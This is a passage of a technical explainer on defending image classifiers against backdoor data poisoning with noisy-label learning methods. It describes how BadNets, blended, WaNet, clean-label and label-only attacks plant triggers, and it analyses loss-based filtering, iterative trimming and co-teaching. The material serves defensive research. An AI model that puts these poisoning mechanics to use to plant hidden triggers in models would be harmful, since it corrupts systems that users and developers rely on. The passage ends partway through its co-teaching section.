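# Using noisy-label learning methods to defend against backdoor poisoning

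## Backdoor poisoning and label noise: the defender's problem

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but on any input that contains a particular pattern (the trigger), it outputs a class that an attacker chose in advance (the target class). An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data alone. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of this. In its example, a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing a particular style of reading glasses as the same chosen person. Adding about 50 poisoned examples to a training set of some 600,000 was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

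Label noise is an older problem than backdoor poisoning, and it comes from accidental errors in datasets gathered from the web or labelled by paid crowdworkers. Researchers in noisy-label learning develop training methods that produce accurate classifiers despite these errors. The two problems overlap in the most common kind of backdoor attack, where the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. Those labels are wrong, so a method that finds, ignores or corrects wrong labels might also remove the backdoor.

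### What each side controls

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) attributes this exposure to modern models' need for large amounts of data. Practitioners automate and outsource collection, and much of the data comes from anonymous sources that nobody has checked. A defender in this position controls the training but not the data.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) assume that the attacker can alter the training set in any way but cannot change the model's architecture, its loss function or any other part of training. The defender controls all of those but doesn't know which examples the attacker altered and has no separate data known to be clean.

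The defender wants a model that classifies ordinary inputs well and ignores the trigger. Write $f$ for the trained classifier, $(x, y)$ for a test input and its true class, $G(x)$ for the same input with the trigger applied, and $t$ for the target class. Two numbers then measure success:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(G(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate (ASR) without the condition $y \neq t$, which excludes images that already belong to the target class. Under that definition, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a test set with ten equal classes, because it classifies the target class correctly. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures ASR only on triggered images from one source class,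 and also reports the rate for a model trained on entirely correct labels. That model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", because it confuses dogs with cats anyway. An ASR of 6% can therefore mean that a defence has fully succeeded when the attack targets dogs and cats, but that the backdoor has survived when it targets trucks and deer.

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy each mean little alone. Huang and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to the training updates. It cut the ASR of one attack from 100% to 14.56%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 94.92% to 44.24%, an unacceptable loss.

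### Three forms of poison

The standard backdoor attack follows BadNets. The attacker picks some training images, stamps a small patch (the trigger) on each, and relabels them all as the target class. These relabelled images are called dirty-label poisons. Later attacks kept the relabelling but made the trigger harder to see. The blended attack mixes a faint second picture $p$ into the whole image $x$, giving $G(x) = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda p$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. WaNet slightly warps the image.

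Anyone who compares images with labels can notice a truck labelled "cat", even if the trigger is faint. A clean-label poison avoids this because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea and identified its main difficulty. If a network can recognise the cat from its ordinary features, it will probably ignore the trigger, and the attack fails. The attacker therefore first distorts the images so that they are hard to classify without the trigger. Huang and colleagues distorted a quarter of the target-class images (2.5% of the training set) and added the trigger to them, and the undefended model reached an ASR of about 99%.

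In a label-only backdoor attack, the attacker changes labels but leaves every training image as it was, so the trigger first appears at test time. Dey and Islam study one such attack, FLIP, which mislabels only 3% of the training set yet makes the model classify 99.7% of triggered source-class images as the target class.

### A running example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images divided equally among ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 images from the nine classes other than "cat", stamps a 2×2 square on each, and relabels them "cat". The poisoning rate, the share of all training examples that the attacker has altered, is 5%. (An attacker who drew from all ten classes would pick about 250 real cats, whose labels would stay correct. Leaving cats out makes every poisoned label an error.)

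Huang and colleagues ran this kind of attack at the same rate, on the same dataset, with a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. Without a defence they obtained these results:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 94.92% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 94.14% | 98.25% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 94.29% | 98.64% |

A developer who looked only at the left-hand column of percentages would think the CIFAR-10 classifier was good and deploy it. Abbasi and colleagues likewise say that the BadNets attack barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs.

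### Three kinds of label noise

Noisy-label researchers classify label errors by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Let $y$ be the true class of an example, $\tilde{y}$ the label it carries in the dataset, and $K$ the number of classes.

Symmetric noise is the simplest. With probability $\delta$ a label changes, and each of the other classes is equally likely to replace it:

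$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = \begin{cases} 1-\delta & j = i \\ \delta/(K-1) & j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

In class-dependent noise, some labeling errors are more common than others. Dogs may be mislabeled as cats more often than as trucks, but each error is equally likely for every dog image. A table of probabilities $T_{ij}$, with one row for each true class, describes the process completely: $P(\tilde{y} = j \mid x, y = i) = T_{ij}$ for every image $x$.

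Input-dependent noise does not have that last restriction, so $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$ cannot be simplified. Islam and colleagues give the example of a dog photographed at such low contrast that only its silhouette is visible, which an annotator could easily mistake for a black cat. A sharp photograph of the same dog would be much less likely to be mislabeled.

An error rate of 5% is low for noisy-label research, where experiments commonly corrupt 20% or 40% of the labels and some go much higher, but here the errors are all in one class. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 set, all 2,500 wrong labels are "cat". Added to the 5,000 real cats, they make a third of that class wrong, while the other nine classes contain no errors. Symmetric noise at 5% would also produce 2,500 wrong labels, but only about 250 of them would be "cat", and 95% of the images labelled "cat" would still be cats.

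### Loss, memorisation and the order of learning

Most noisy-label methods detect errors through the training loss. The cross-entropy loss of one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's recorded label. For example, a half-trained model might output 0.90 for "truck" and 0.02 for "cat" on a photograph of a truck. If the recorded label is "truck", the loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$. If an annotator mislabeled the photograph as "cat", the loss is $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.91$, about 37 times as large. The loss is high because the label conflicts with what the model has learned from the other images.

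That disagreement fades with training, because a large network trained for long enough will fit almost any labels, even random ones. Once the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 for this truck, the loss falls to 0.02 and the error no longer stands out. Researchers call it memorisation when a model reproduces a wrong label on a training example although nothing in the image supports it.

Memorisation usually comes late in training, which is useful for defence. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured the delay on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after giving 20% of the training images a random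 wrong label. After five passes through the data (epochs), the network predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images. It had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 98% by epoch 200. Meanwhile, accuracy on clean test images fell from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, saw the same sequence on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, and explained it through the gradient, which sets the direction of each training update. An example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $p_c - y_c$ for each class $c$, where $p_c$ is the model's predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 otherwise. At the start the model gives every class a probability of roughly 0.1, so each example pushes the model towards its own label with about the same strength,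 $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. Correctly labelled trucks far outnumber mislabelled ones, so the model learns what a truck looks like. Later in training, in the numerical example above, a correctly labelled truck contributes only $0.90 - 1 = -0.10$, while the truck labelled "cat" contributes $0.02 - 1 = -0.98$. The mislabelled examples now dominate the updates, and the model begins to memorise them. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, so it is not specific to deep networks.

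This leads to the small-loss rule: early in training, examples with low loss probably have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this rule a cornerstone of a vast number of noisy-label algorithms.

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but not always. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order on modular arithmetic and MNIST when each update uses the entire training set instead of a small random batch. Ordinary training uses small batches, so it is unclear how much this result matters in practice.

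Another exception is more directly relevant to backdoors because the wrong labels are consistent. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested noise that changed each affected label to the next digit up. With 40% of labels wrong, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label after one epoch, compared with 0.8% when the same number of errors was spread evenly over the other digits. Hardly any of that 21% came from memorising individual images. The network had learned to confuse each digit with the next, and it did so on correctly labelled images too.

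### Where the analogy holds

With these definitions the relation between backdoors and label noise can be exact. Let $s(x) = 1$ if a training image carries the trigger and $s(x) = 0$ if it does not, and let $y$ be the class of the object in the picture, which a small square does not change. In the running example

$$P(\tilde{y} = t \mid x, y) = 1 \ \text{ if } s(x) = 1, \qquad P(\tilde{y} = y \mid x, y) = 1 \ \text{ if } s(x) = 0.$$

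This is input-dependent label noise as Islam and colleagues define it, because two truck images can have different probabilities of a wrong label depending on whether they contain the trigger. Within each class, the trigger determines exactly which labels are wrong. Averaging over images discards this information and makes the process look like class-dependent noise, with one in eighteen images from each of the other classes labeled "cat".

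Ordinary input-dependent errors occur mostly on images that are hard to classify, and the wrong label is often plausible. A backdoor trigger, however, works on easy and hard images alike, so even an obvious truck can be labeled "cat".

Baygorrea and Gomes point out that under class-dependent noise the wrong label carries no information about the input beyond its true class. Nothing in the inputs then shows which labels are wrong, so a network can fit the individual errors only by memorising them. In a backdoor attack, the trigger marks the wrong labels, and the network can fit all 2,500 errors with the single rule "square means cat". This rule also carries over to new images, which memorised mistakes mostly do not. That is why an amount of noise that hardly affects clean accuracy can produce an ASR of 100%. The usual test of a noisy-label method, accuracy on clean images, would therefore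 not reveal whether the backdoor had survived.

Clean-label poisoning does not fit the analogy with label noise. Every label is correct, so $\tilde{y} = y$ and the noise rate is zero. An auditor who knew every true class would find no labels to correct, and the backdoor would remain. A noisy-label method might still catch some of the poisoned examples despite their correct labels, because the attacker has made them hard to classify and their loss may be high.

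Label-only backdoors are the opposite extreme, because the images are genuine and only the labels are false. The poisoned training set therefore contains label noise in the strictest sense, except that an attacker chose the errors.

In 2021 and 2022 researchers began to work on this overlap directly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) aimed to train clean models on poisoned data, and identified how quickly networks learn backdoored examples as a weakness that defenders could exploit. Huang and colleagues used a loss function from the noisy-label literature in one stage of their defence. They had found that when a network learns features from unlabelled images, poisoned images lie close to others of their true class, so training a classifier on those features resembles learning with noisy labels. The broader question was whether existing noisy-label algorithms, built for scattered human mistakes,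 would defend against backdoors if simply run on the poisoned set. For any algorithm that relies on the small-loss rule, the answer depends largely on whether a triggered truck labelled "cat" still has a high loss when the algorithm measures it.

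## Why backdoor labels are fitted early, and when low loss misleads

At the start of training, an image of a truck with the trigger and the label "cat" has about the same loss as every other image, $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, because an untrained model gives each of the ten classes roughly equal probability. Its loss then rises as the model learns what trucks look like, since "cat" becomes a less likely answer, and falls as the model learns to associate the trigger square with "cat".

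Suppose the model's score for "truck" on this image is 4 points above its score for every other class, and the square adds $s$ points to the score for "cat". The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives

$$P(\text{cat}) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{4} + e^{s} + 8}.$$

If the model has learned nothing about the square ($s = 0$), the loss is 4.15, and the small-loss rule correctly marks the example as suspect. The loss falls to 0.76 at $s = 4$ and to 0.02 at $s = 8$, where the same rule passes the poisoned example as clean. Whether the rule catches the example therefore depends on how quickly $s$ grows compared with everything else the model is learning.

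### What a shared trigger does to the first update

A linear model is simple enough to work this out by hand. Its score for each class is a weighted sum of input features, and each training update changes the weight from feature $j$ to class $c$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i (y_{i,c} - p_{i,c})\, x_{i,j},$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the value of the feature in example $i$, and $y$ and $p$ stand for the recorded label and the predicted probability, as before. Let the trigger be a single feature that equals 1 on the 2,500 poisoned images of the running example and 0 on all the others. Only the poisoned images then affect its weights. At the start every prediction is 0.1, and every poisoned label is "cat", so the total push on the trigger-to-cat weight is

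$$2{,}500 \times (1 - 0.1) = 2{,}250.$$

If the same 2,500 images get random labels instead, about one in ten will be labeled "cat" by chance and contribute $+0.9$, while the rest contribute $-0.1$. The average contribution is $0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. The sum over 2,500 images therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of $0.3 \times \sqrt{2{,}500} = 15$. The push from consistent labels is 150 times the typical push from random ones, even though the number of wrong labels is nearly the same.

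Genuine features rarely match a label as closely as the trigger does. For example, a "wheel" feature might appear in 3,000 of the 5,000 trucks and in 4,500 images of other classes, mostly cars. Its initial push towards "truck" would be $3{,}000 \times 0.9 - 4{,}500 \times 0.1 = 2{,}250$, the same as the trigger's, although wheels appear in three times as many images. The pushes differ after the first update. A model that relied on wheels alone could do no better than give "truck" a probability of 0.4, because 60% of the images with wheels show something else. The trigger square appears only with the label "cat", so its weight can keep growing until the loss on the poisoned images is close to zero.

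This calculation illustrates consistency but does not model a deep network. A deep network has to learn to detect the square from pixels, rather than being given the trigger as a feature. It does this from small batches of images while also learning to recognize trucks and cats.

In real networks, label errors that agree with each other lower test accuracy more than random errors in some cases but not in others. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, compared random errors with systematic ones, where all the mislabelled images of a class receive the same wrong label. With 30% of labels wrong in a small subset of MNIST, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 91.18% under random errors and 80.74% under systematic ones. On CIFAR-10, the two accuracies were almost the same (73.60% and 73.47%).

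Correctly labelled images still counteract systematic errors of this kind. If 30% of trucks are labelled "car", the other 70% look the same and are labelled "truck", so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones during training. No correctly labelled image contains a backdoor trigger, so the correct labels don't counteract the association between the trigger and the wrong label.

### Room for a second rule

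In the linear model, the trigger had a weight that no clean image used. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this kind of spare room into a general condition for when backdoors are possible. Let $h^*$ be the true classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Take $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and assign each set a label $b_i$, either $-1$ or $+1$. The learner can memorise these sets if, for every possible assignment, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

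$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)] = 1.$$

The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. Because of the second condition, the classifier must still be right on essentially every clean input. The capacity therefore counts how many arbitrary extra rules a model can hold at no cost in clean accuracy. ("Memorisation" here means fitting a whole set of unusual inputs, not a single wrong label.)

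For a backdoor, one such set is enough: all the triggered inputs whose true class is not the target. Manoj and Blum proved that if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's available triggers can produce, then a successful attack exists. If it is 0, no attack can succeed. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

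where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. A defender who collects ten times as much clean data lowers the poisoning rate but doesn't prevent the attack.

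A linear classifier can have positive or zero capacity, depending on the clean data. If the inputs have $d$ features but clean data vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every digit, so a classifier can put any weight on a corner pixel without changing its predictions on clean images, and an attacker can use a white corner pixel as the trigger. If there are enough unused directions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker needn't know anything about the data. If clean data instead fill a solid region around a boundary that must pass through the origin, the capacity is 0, because any change to the classifier misclassifies some clean inputs.

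The theorem covers only two classes and assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect classifier and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. A learner with stricter requirements can sometimes detect the attack. Manoj and Blum showed this for linear classifiers when the trigger is no larger than the margin, the gap between the clean data and the decision boundary. A learner required to keep the full margin cannot fit the poisoned set perfectly, and this failure reveals the contamination.

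For deep networks, the formula also greatly overestimates how many poisoned images an attacker needs. A network's VC dimension is at least on the order of its number of weights, which is in the hundreds of thousands even for small image models. The formula would therefore require more poisoned images than CIFAR-10 has images, whereas Shen and Sanghavi needed only 250. Because the theory describes the classifier at the end of training, it explains how a backdoor can coexist with high clean accuracy but not why a network would learn the backdoor early.

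Manoj and Blum proved that removing poisoned examples and learning a classifier that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems, in that an algorithm for one yields an algorithm for the other. The proof assumes that poisoned examples are a limited share of the data and that the learner knows which triggers are possible. Under those assumptions, it makes sense for noisy-label defences to look for poisoned examples, but the theorem doesn't identify a signal that would find them, and loss is only one candidate.

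*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) examines how strong a trigger must be, using two classes of normally distributed points. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger), and relabels them. In a linear classifier, the poison tilts the weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point is also shifted by $\alpha$ in the same direction, so the total effect grows as $\pi\alpha^2$. An attacker who uses one hundredth as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger for the same effect.

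Seddik and Seddik then added one neuron that responds to the square of a feature, and aligned that feature with the trigger. The effect grows as $\pi\alpha^4$, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3 times stronger. This suggests the linear calculation above underestimates how well a network can exploit a trigger once it learns its own features. Seddik and Seddik fixed the alignment in advance to keep the mathematics exact. Their main tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used artificial points drawn from normal distributions fitted to the images. Like the capacity theorem, their result describes the finished model, not how fast it learns.

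### Two conflicting observations

Two experiments measured the order of learning directly, and they reached opposite results.

After each epoch, Shen and Sanghavi checked whether the model's prediction for each training example matched the recorded label. They did this for CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, with 40% systematic errors, and with 250 backdoor poisons, and made a similar comparison for an image generator trained on a mixture of digits and clothing. Early in training, all of these models did better on the clean examples than on the bad ones. Backdoor poison seemed to behave like any other bad data, so they built a defence that repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss and retrains.

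*Anti-Backdoor Learning* reported that average loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones under all nine attacks it tested, each of which poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. The other three were SIG, which overlays faint stripes on the image, and FC and LBA, which choose their triggers by optimisation.

| | Shen and Sanghavi | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* |
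|---|---|---|
| Attack | Small watermark, such as an X or L | Nine attacks, including BadNets |
| Poisoned examples | 250 (about 0.5%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| Network | 16-layer WideResNet | 16-layer WideResNet, narrow version |
| Measure | Accuracy on each group | Average loss on each group |
| Ahead early in training | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* responds to the conflict by noting that the earlier experiments covered only simple BadNets attacks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BadNets is also one of the nine attacks in the later experiments, and one of the six whose loss vanished within two epochs. If networks fitted clean examples first in 2018 because the patches were simple, the same order should have appeared for BadNets in 2021.

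The different measures don't explain the disagreement either. A model that misclassifies an example gives the recorded label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average loss on the poisoned examples is 0.05, the model misclassifies at most 7% of them. An average loss near zero implies an accuracy near 100%, so Shen and Sanghavi's measure would also have shown the poisoned examples being fitted ahead of the clean ones.

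The poisoning rate is a better candidate. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also trained on BadNets at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher rates. In the linear calculation, the initial push also grows with the number of poisons, from 225 with 250 poisons to 4,500 with 5,000. At a 10% rate, a network trains on 10,000 triggered images in two epochs, but at 0.5% this would take 40 epochs, and by then the network would have fitted most of the clean data too.

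But the lowest rate in that comparison was still twice Shen and Sanghavi's, and neither group repeated the other's experiment. Other differences could also matter. In their label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi used a network ten times as wide and plain gradient descent. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* used momentum, which adds part of each previous update to the next one and, at its setting of 0.9, can make the effective step ten times as long. If Shen and Sanghavi trained their backdoored model in the same way as their label-noise models, it learned much less in one epoch than the models in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* did. Shen and Sanghavi did not settle when their pattern would fail, and the two results remain unreconciled.

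*Anti-Backdoor Learning* also argues that fast learning is a weakness attackers can't easily avoid, because an attack whose trigger is hard to learn will fail or need many more poisoned examples. In its experiments, stronger attacks tended to be learned faster. The three slow attacks had the three lowest success rates: 88.52% for FC, 99.13% for LBA and 99.46% for SIG. However, only FC was clearly weaker. LBA and SIG still succeeded almost every time, so an attacker may be able to slow the learning down and keep a high success rate.

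### Newer evidence on how networks learn triggers

Many researchers now treat it as established that models learn backdoored samples faster than clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, lists the faster fall in loss on backdoored samples among the key insights behind defences that act during training.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison for *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025). They estimated the mutual information between the images and the network's last hidden layer, meaning how much the layer's activity reveals about the image. The network learned the poisoned images quickly, in the first phase of training. Its last layer also kept more information about them than about clean images, even late in training.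 The researchers attribute this to the network encoding both the trigger and the original object in each poisoned image. If so, a network that calls a triggered truck "cat" still represents the truck, and a defender could use that information. Because the poisoning rate was 10%, as in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the result doesn't help explain what Shen and Sanghavi saw at 0.5%.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer shortcut from the input to the classifier of a 16-layer WideResNet, and averaged the shortcut's output with that of the deep branch. In the early epochs, under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate (ASR) and lower clean accuracy than the deep branch. After one epoch on BadNets data, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's features, but in the deep branch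 they were more spread out and often near other images of their true class.

Zhu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one from the linear calculation. Poisoned images share a pattern that a few neurons can link to the target class, so their gradients reinforce each other, whereas clean images are varied and need a deeper network. Their experiment also shows that the number of epochs does not by itself determine how a model responds to poisoned images, since at the same point in training the shortcut had largely learned the trigger but the deep branch had not.

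### What the scoring model has learned

A defender who ranks training examples by loss needs a model to compute those losses, called the scoring model. It may be the classifier itself partway through training, or a separate model trained only for scoring. Whether poisoned examples look suspicious depends mainly on what data the scoring model was trained on and how much of that data it has fitted.

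The table shows the loss to expect on four kinds of training example, all showing trucks, at three stages.

| Training example | Trigger not learned | Trigger learned, clean data partly learned | All training data fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck, labelled "truck" | Low | Low | Low |
| Unusual truck, labelled "truck" | High | High | Low |
| Truck mislabelled by accident | High | High | Low |
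| Triggered truck, labelled "cat" | High | **Low** | **Low** |

If the scoring model has learned to recognize trucks but not the trigger, dirty-label poison has high loss, like other label errors, and the small-loss rule filters it out. Once the model has learned the trigger, the poison has low loss, so a defender who keeps the low-loss examples keeps the poison and discards unusual trucks. If the model has fitted every example, loss no longer separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

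Shen and Sanghavi's results fit this account. Their filter removed most of the poison when they stopped training the scoring model early, but performed poorly when they didn't. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which a model trained on the entire poisoned set gives most of the poisoned examples a low loss. Its defence therefore looks for poison among the lowest-loss examples, whereas Shen and Sanghavi looked among the highest-loss ones.

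Hard clean examples, which are correctly labelled but still have a high loss, cause trouble in both situations. In the running example, if the scoring model has not learned the trigger, discarding the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss at best removes all 2,500 poisons along with 2,500 clean images. Those clean images will be the unusual ones that a classifier most needs in training.

The ranking is unlikely to be that good. A dog looks somewhat like a cat, so the model might give "cat" a probability of 0.25 on a dog image with the trigger, for a loss of 1.39. A badly lit photograph of a real cat might get only 0.15, for a loss of 1.90. The real cat then looks more suspicious than the poison. Small mistakes like this matter, because if the defense misses only 2% of the poisons, 50 remain in the training set. According to *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, some powerful attacks can succeed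 with 50 or 100.

When the scoring model has learned the trigger, the defender looks for poison among the examples with the lowest loss, but easy clean images also have low loss. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* tested ordinary training with 10% BadNets poison and found that, after 20 epochs, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. That is about 130 of the 5,000 poisoned images. Random selection would have given 10%. The share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

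*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports a more encouraging result: most low-loss examples are poisoned, although some clean ones have similar losses. Both findings are consistent with the network learning poisoned examples faster on average. By epoch 20 the network has also fitted many clean images, and when both groups have losses near zero, tiny differences in loss determine the ranking.

The high-loss examples are not a safe training set in this situation either. They include the hard clean images, which the defender wants, but also the accidental label errors that noisy-label methods are meant to remove. If a dataset contains both a backdoor and accidental errors, it has bad labels at both ends of the loss ranking, and no single threshold removes both.

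A defender can't tell the stage from the losses, because a low loss can come from real features or from a trigger. Clean accuracy doesn't help either, and measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. However, the defender can control how the scoring model is trained. Stopping early may leave the trigger unlearned if the poisoning rate is low, but at 10% most of the attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* needed only two epochs. Training the scoring model on a small trusted set, or learning its features without labels, avoids exposing it to the false labels.

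## Keeping low-loss examples: trimming, co-teaching and robust losses

The most direct use of the small-loss rule is to discard the examples with the highest loss and train on the rest. Shen and Sanghavi's defence does this, and they tested it on backdoors as well as ordinary label errors.

### Iterative trimming

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of training example $i$ under a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the $n$ examples that the defender wants to keep. Ordinary training minimises the sum of all $n$ losses. Shen and Sanghavi instead choose the weights and the set of kept examples $S$ together:

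$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor}\ \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, even for linear regression. Their method, iterative trimmed loss minimisation, approximates it by alternating between the two choices:

1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example, including those discarded earlier, and keep the $\alpha n$ examples with the lowest loss.
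3. Train again on the kept examples only.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The trimming method restarts a neural network from random weights in every round. It also trains the network for a whole round before selecting examples again, because a group of bad examples can mislead a single update more easily than a full training run. On CIFAR-10 with 40% systematic label errors, trimming raised test accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%. A model trained on only the correctly labelled examples reached 90.14%.

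Shen and Sanghavi proved a guarantee for generalised linear models, in which the output is a known function $\omega$ of a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$. A clean example has $y = \omega(\phi(x)^\top \theta^*) + e$, where $\theta^*$ are the true weights and $e$ is random noise of size $\sigma$. A bad example has $y = r + e$, where $r$ can be anything. In the linear case, suppose that enough of the data is clean, that $\alpha$ is below the true clean share, and that there are enough examples for the number of features. Then, with high probability, every round satisfies

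$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| + (\text{terms proportional to } \sigma).$$

The error at least halves each round until it is about as large as the noise. More data doesn't remove the remaining error.

The guarantee assumes that only the outputs are corrupted, but a backdoor attacker also changes the inputs. The proof requires every large subset of the examples to contain enough variation in every feature. If the trigger in the running example is a feature, it equals 0 on all 47,500 clean images, so it doesn't vary within that subset and the proof no longer applies.

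The trimmed-loss objective doesn't favour a clean model either. A network that has learned both the real classes and the rule "square means cat" has a loss near zero on every training example. Its trimmed loss is then near zero whichever examples the defender keeps, and a network without the backdoor can't do better. If trimming removes a backdoor, it's because the defender measured the losses before the network learned the trigger.

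The backdoor experiment depended on this timing. With 250 watermarked images in CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi set $\alpha = 0.98$, which discards about 1,000 images, and ran four rounds with early stopping followed by one full round. They repeated the test for four pairs of source and target classes:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trimming | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, trimming |
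|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90.32% | 90.31% | 97.50% | 0.10% |
| X | 89.83% | 90.02% | 96.30% | 0.60% |
| L | 89.83% | 89.84% | 98.10% | 1.30% |
| L | 90.23% | 89.70% | 97.90% | 1.20% |

The defence almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, although at least 750 of the 1,000 discarded images must have been clean. This is good evidence that a plain noisy-label method can stop a backdoor, but only at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. With 2,500 poisoned images, the same setting of $\alpha$ would leave at least 1,500 of them in the training set.

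A larger discard rate would remove more poison if the ranking stayed as good, but the ranking would probably get worse. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 at several poisoning rates and compared the average loss of clean and poisoned examples. At lower rates, the network learned the backdoor more slowly, and the early loss gap between the two groups was smaller. This supports the idea that the poisoning rate partly explains why Shen and Sanghavi's observations conflict with those in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. It also suggests that trimming works best when poison is rare.

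Repeated trimming can make a bad selection worse, because each new model is trained on the examples kept in the previous round. Shen and Sanghavi saw this when they trained an image generator on handwritten digits mixed with unwanted pictures of clothing. With 30% clothing, 97% of the images kept after five rounds were digits. With 40% clothing, the filter was discarding the digits by the fifth round. They also proved that, on data that mix several linear rules, trimming converges to one of the rules if the starting model is close enough to it and enough of the data follow it. The proof does not require that rule to be the one the defender wants.

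### Co-teaching

Han and colleagues introduced co-teaching in 2018 for training sets with many wrong labels. It applies the small-loss rule within each batch of images, and it uses two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects the share $R(T)$ of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one selected.

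The share kept in epoch $T$ is

$$R(T) = 1 - \rho \min\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\, 1\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the defender's estimate of the noise rate and $T_k$ is often 10. The networks keep almost everything at first, when their losses carry little information. They then discard more and more, so that they reach the full discard rate before they have memorised many wrong labels.

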